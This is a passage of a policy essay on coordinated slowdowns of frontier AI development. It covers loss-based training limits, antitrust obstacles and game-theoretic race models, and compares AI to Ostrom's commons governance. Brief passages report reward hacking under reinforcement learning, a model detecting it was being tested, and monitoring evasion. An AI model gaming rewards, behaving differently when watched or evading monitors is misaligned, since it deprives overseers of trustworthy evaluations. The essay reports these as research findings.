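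Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed limits based on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

*p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and the sum runs over all *N* pieces. A model that always gives the right continuation a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 80% has a loss of 0.22. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers can measure loss early, and can still use it to track improvement after models score 100% on a benchmark.

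But loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

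Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

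Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's tests, its models with stronger pretraining behaved better, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four compared, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect it was being tested. Other evidence supports OpenAI's side, since models can do more without writing out their reasoning as loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor.

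Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already proposed some measures of what happens inside a company. Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

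Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Kaplan's findings lend this some support. Although the amount used in a single run reveals little, he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. But it is difficult to define what counts as AI research under such a limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026) observe in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower rule that leaves room for safety work and products, but they would still rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies relabel capabilities research as something else.

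### Losing the lead

A developer that slows down alone is like Hardin's herder who keeps an animal back. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that every company complies, and that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

It is hard to tell how much of a lead Anthropic can give up. Its November internal model scored 186.3, compared with 176.4 for OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration, and it had no score for OpenAI's stronger, unreleased model.

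If Lifland's estimate is right, the training delay gives rivals very little. A critic cannot claim both that the delay surrenders the lead and that it changes almost nothing. The release pause, however, can cost Anthropic sales without slowing its research.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks had told the two companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability should discipline AI companies.

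Anthropic's delay partly meets that demand, because the company did not make it conditional on a law. Amodei's proposals also concern frontier models, so most small custom models should fall outside them, though that depends on how "frontier" is defined. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for the compute threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would cover more efficient models but also more companies.

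Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives. A company can pay for damage only up to what it owns, which would not cover a catastrophe.

Karpf distrusts the plan for another reason: he thinks the industry cannot restrain itself, because Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his financial interests. He noted in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares. The sale raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That conflict is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law, but a weaker reason to reject mandatory testing, since a company with mixed motives needs outside checks more than most.

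### Too little time, and rivals abroad

Lifland supports much of the plan but thinks it is far too small. He believes that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two disagree most about how hard alignment is. If alignment takes a year or two of careful work, a waiting period and better testing might provide much of that work, but they would hardly help if it takes a decade.

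Unused advances can also build up during a slowdown. If developers keep finding better methods but are not allowed to use them, they can catch up quickly once the limit ends, or someone can steal the methods before then. Larsen and colleagues accept this risk because even a temporary limit gains time. They think a limit does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained.

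Competition with China limits how long American companies can slow down alone. Amodei estimates that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The extra year or two he wants would outlast that lead unless the United States can also slow China down. He would do this through export controls on chips, while seeking cooperation on safety. Lifland concludes from the same short lead that an international agreement is probably necessary. He thinks an American pause would show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China. So far, the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

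## How far the comparison with shared resources holds

The case for a joint slowdown resembles the case for limiting fishing boats, but Ostrom drew her design principles from groups that depended on the resource they protected. AI developers differ from those groups in what they share, who gets hurt and what the law allows them to agree to.

### What AI developers share

One developer's better training method does not make its rivals' models worse, whereas each boat's catch in a fishery leaves fewer fish for the others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) treats safety as a public good, something available to all that one person's use does not reduce. The usual problem with a public good is that too few people pay for it. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sees this problem in preparations for an AI accident, where developers invest too little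 because the benefits are spread widely but the costs are concentrated.

The closest thing AI has to a fish stock is the margin between what models can do and what safeguards can handle. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats this margin as shrinking with each advance in the most capable model and slowly recovering through safety research. Once models are ahead of safety, the danger lasts until safety catches up, even if every developer pauses. A developer that pushes ahead therefore takes some of the margin from the others. But nobody can measure this margin the way Maine's scientists survey young lobsters.

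A bigger difference is who bears the harm. Fishers who overfish lose their own livelihoods, but most of the people an engineered disease would kill have no part in building AI. A rule can therefore suit every developer and still protect the public poorly, as the chemical industry's codes did with routine pollution.

### Five design principles applied to AI

Clear membership is hard to achieve in AI. Six companies signed the White House Accord and sixteen made the Seoul commitments, but no group can keep newcomers from training models the way a Maine harbour gang keeps strangers off its water. Better training methods also make entry cheaper each year. A newcomer that ignores the rules can undercut companies that follow them, much as roving buyers undermined local restraint in the urchin fisheries.

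The comparison is also weaker for open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to run and modify. They cannot recall the copies or add safeguards to them, so a revised norm covers only their later models, whereas a fishing community can apply tighter rules to every boat the next day.

The people most affected by frontier AI have little say in its safety norms. Maine's lobster fishers can vote on their trap limits, but the public has no vote on a safety framework or on who sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Legislatures give people an indirect say, but only within their own borders, which does not help people in countries that use frontier AI without building it. Some communities that Baggio and colleagues studied did well even though users could not change the rules, but those users depended on the resource themselves.

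Monitoring has improved the most. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which is about as close as developers have come to fishers counting one another's traps. Lawfare notes that they tested only publicly released models, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators. METR's work inside Anthropic went further. But the monitors in Ostrom's successful cases answered to the users of the resource, and an evaluator who depends on the developer for access does not answer to the public in that way. The audits that Illinois requires have not yet begun.

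Developers have almost no graduated sanctions among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum has no equivalent of a harbour gang's warning knot. State laws in New York and Illinois come closer because they allow heavier fines for repeated violations, but a company can avoid a fine by promising less.

The last of the five principles, support from higher authority, gives a mixed result. Governments have let each company write its own framework, and several governments now enforce those frameworks. But they are much less willing to let companies write rules together.

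### When rivals may not make rules together

Agreement should be easier among a handful of developers than among Bodrum's 400 fishers. Having fewer rivals may also reduce the pressure to race. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. But an agreement among a few large companies to hold back looks like a cartel.

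Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a joint pause in this category. Even if the court weighed benefits against harms instead, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

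Felstead compares three versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a safety test and others pause work on similar models:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but rivals may not follow.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back the others' products.
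- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, the pause is firmest and the legal risk is highest.

The features that make a pause credible, such as commitments, notification, verification and penalties, also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. Several of them correspond to Ostrom's principles, which lobster gangs follow when they watch their members and punish cheats. If AI companies did the same, a plaintiff could use it as evidence against them.

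On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argued that the companies' leaders had used public statements on the day of his call to agree to slow down, and that subscribers would get less for their money. Publicly endorsing an idea is not necessarily an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason for caution.

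Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worries that the regulations would keep newcomers out while the exemption let incumbents cooperate.

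Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies on what companies may do. One pointed out that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law, which matters when the technology changes quickly. Felstead notes that a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the problem, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors.

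### A race between two developers

Models of technology races can show when a voluntary promise would hold if the law allowed it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) starts with two developers. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, at a cost of *c*, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. The two share a benefit *b* from their current products in proportion to their speed. The first to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. A developer that wins by skipping precautions has a probability *d* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

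A developer's average payoff per round depends on what both of them do:

- Both safe: *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c*
- Safe against an unsafe rival: *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c*
- Unsafe against a safe rival: (1 − *d*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1))
- Both unsafe: (1 − *d*) × (*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2)

In their simulations, Han and colleagues set *b* at 4, *c* at 1, *s* at 1.5, *W* at 100 and *B* at 10,000. Two safe developers then each earn 10,000/200 + 2 − 1, or 51 per round. The table gives the other payoffs for four levels of risk.

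| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Safe alone | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 0.6 | 145 | 73 |
| 30% | 51 | 0.6 | 107 | 54 |
| 60% | 51 | 0.6 | 61 | 31 |
| 70% | 51 | 0.6 | 46 | 23 |

When the chance of disaster is 60%, the developers face the same problem as Hardin's herders. If the rival keeps its safeguards, a developer gets 61 by dropping its own and 51 by keeping them. If the rival drops its safeguards, the developer gets 31 by doing the same and only 0.6 by keeping its own. Each does better by dropping its safeguards whatever the other does, but if both drop them, each gets 31 instead of the 51 it would get if both kept them.

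A matching promise, in which each developer agrees to stay safe if the other does, changes the result on its own only when the risk is above about 67%. At 70%, a developer that breaks the promise earns 46 instead of 51, so it has no reason to cheat. The promise is still useful, because a developer that expected its rival to drop its safeguards would drop its own too. Below about 67%, a developer gains by cheating on a safe rival, so the promise needs a penalty for breaking it.

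### How a sanction changes the race

In the model, the penalty for breaking a promise is a loss of speed, starting in the round after the breach. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that other developers could slow down a developer that breaks its promise by refusing to collaborate with it or by reporting its misconduct.

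Suppose the risk is 60% and the penalty does not harm the honest developer. If the penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 1, the cheat still wins narrowly because of its first fast round. But the race takes longer, so its average payoff falls from 61 to about 41, less than the 51 it would have earned by keeping its promise. If the penalty cuts its speed to 0.5, the honest developer wins the prize and the cheat earns about 1.3.

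The milder penalty deters a developer that calculates its payoffs. If the rival cheats anyway, the penalty does not help the honest developer, which loses the race and earns about 1 per round. Sanctions can also slow the company that imposes them, for example when it gives up a useful partnership.

Threatening to retaliate in kind does not work in this model. If a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's choice from the previous round, a rival that cheats from the start gains a half-step lead. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its lead and wins the whole prize, and its payoff is still about 61. A one-round recognition lag in a 100-step race is enough to defeat the threat. Real developers rarely win or lose everything by so small a margin, so the model exaggerates the effect, but the same problem arises whenever a short lead is very valuable.

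Han and colleagues then let developers choose whether to make a promise. It takes effect only if both agree, and only those who break it face a penalty, from either the other developer or an outside institution. In simulations with 100 players who tended to copy the strategy with the highest payoff, this option reduced unsafe behaviour when the risk was in the middle range and penalties were weak. Cheats persisted when punishing them reduced the punisher's own payoff. When the risk was low, most players declined to promise and raced.

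The researchers count that last result as a success, because at low risk both developers earn more by racing. But those payoffs leave out the effects on everyone else. At a 30% risk, racing raises the developers' combined payoff by about 6 per round, from 102 to 108. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth more than about 13% of the prize, the expected harm to them would exceed that gain. A catastrophe that killed many people could do harm far greater than the value of any company's prize, yet the developers' incentive to race would not change.

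### Whether shared danger is enough

Fudenberg and Koh's model makes a disaster end both firms' profits, whichever firm's model causes it. Each firm can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *β*. Whether the firms hold back depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how likely a disaster is if they race:

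- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they cannot sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, it no longer pays to race at all times, and a joint slowdown can hold.

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research advances at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If it advances at 90% of the maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that limits itself to the pace of that research gives up less growth.

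Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide a stronger model for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, where the outcome depends on expectations, a slowdown lasts only if firms discover one another's internal progress soon enough. Embedded evaluators could help if they can tell rivals what they find.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. If a disaster would hurt every developer equally whoever caused it, a developer faces the same loss from a disaster whether it goes first or lets a rival go first. That loss therefore doesn't affect its choice, which depends instead on its fear of coming second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that stops can reduce the danger, because its rival may catch up and then stop too. The disagreement is over how rivals respond to restraint, which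 was also the weak point in Anthropic's argument against pausing alone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took their opponent's last move into account, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This makes companies that are behind, including newcomers, the hardest to bring into an agreement. However, players in an experiment have much less to lose than a company does.

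### Many rule-makers or one

Several researchers have nonetheless applied Ostrom's ideas to AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses her principles to classify ways of sharing datasets, model weights and computing power. The comparison is closest for computing power, since two groups cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once. But a community can share all three resources fairly and still build a dangerous model.

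Other work draws on polycentric governance, in which many authorities with overlapping powers make rules at different levels. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that Ostrom's principles restrain destructive competition within a group while leaving room for experiments. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), several centres of authority provide backups if one fails, and their diversity helps the system adapt.

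The best argument for this approach is Ostrom's point that many rule-makers are more likely than one to find a rule that works. Twelve companies, three American states and the European Union are already trying different rules, and each can learn from the others' mistakes.

But an AI disaster may spread beyond where it starts. If Maine's seven lobster zones each try a rule with an even chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 127 in 128. A fishery can survive one bad rule in one zone, but a single failure in AI could harm everyone. Fishing communities also have reason to copy a neighbour's rule that saves fish, whereas AI developers may copy the wrong rule because it saves money.

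*The Digital Gorilla* partly answers this by calling for coordination on existential risks and diversity elsewhere. This division is sensible because a company can experiment with how it reports test results without creating an existential risk. But the paper proposes coordinating through treaties, standards bodies and multilateral agreements, which are among the slowest ways to make or revise a rule.
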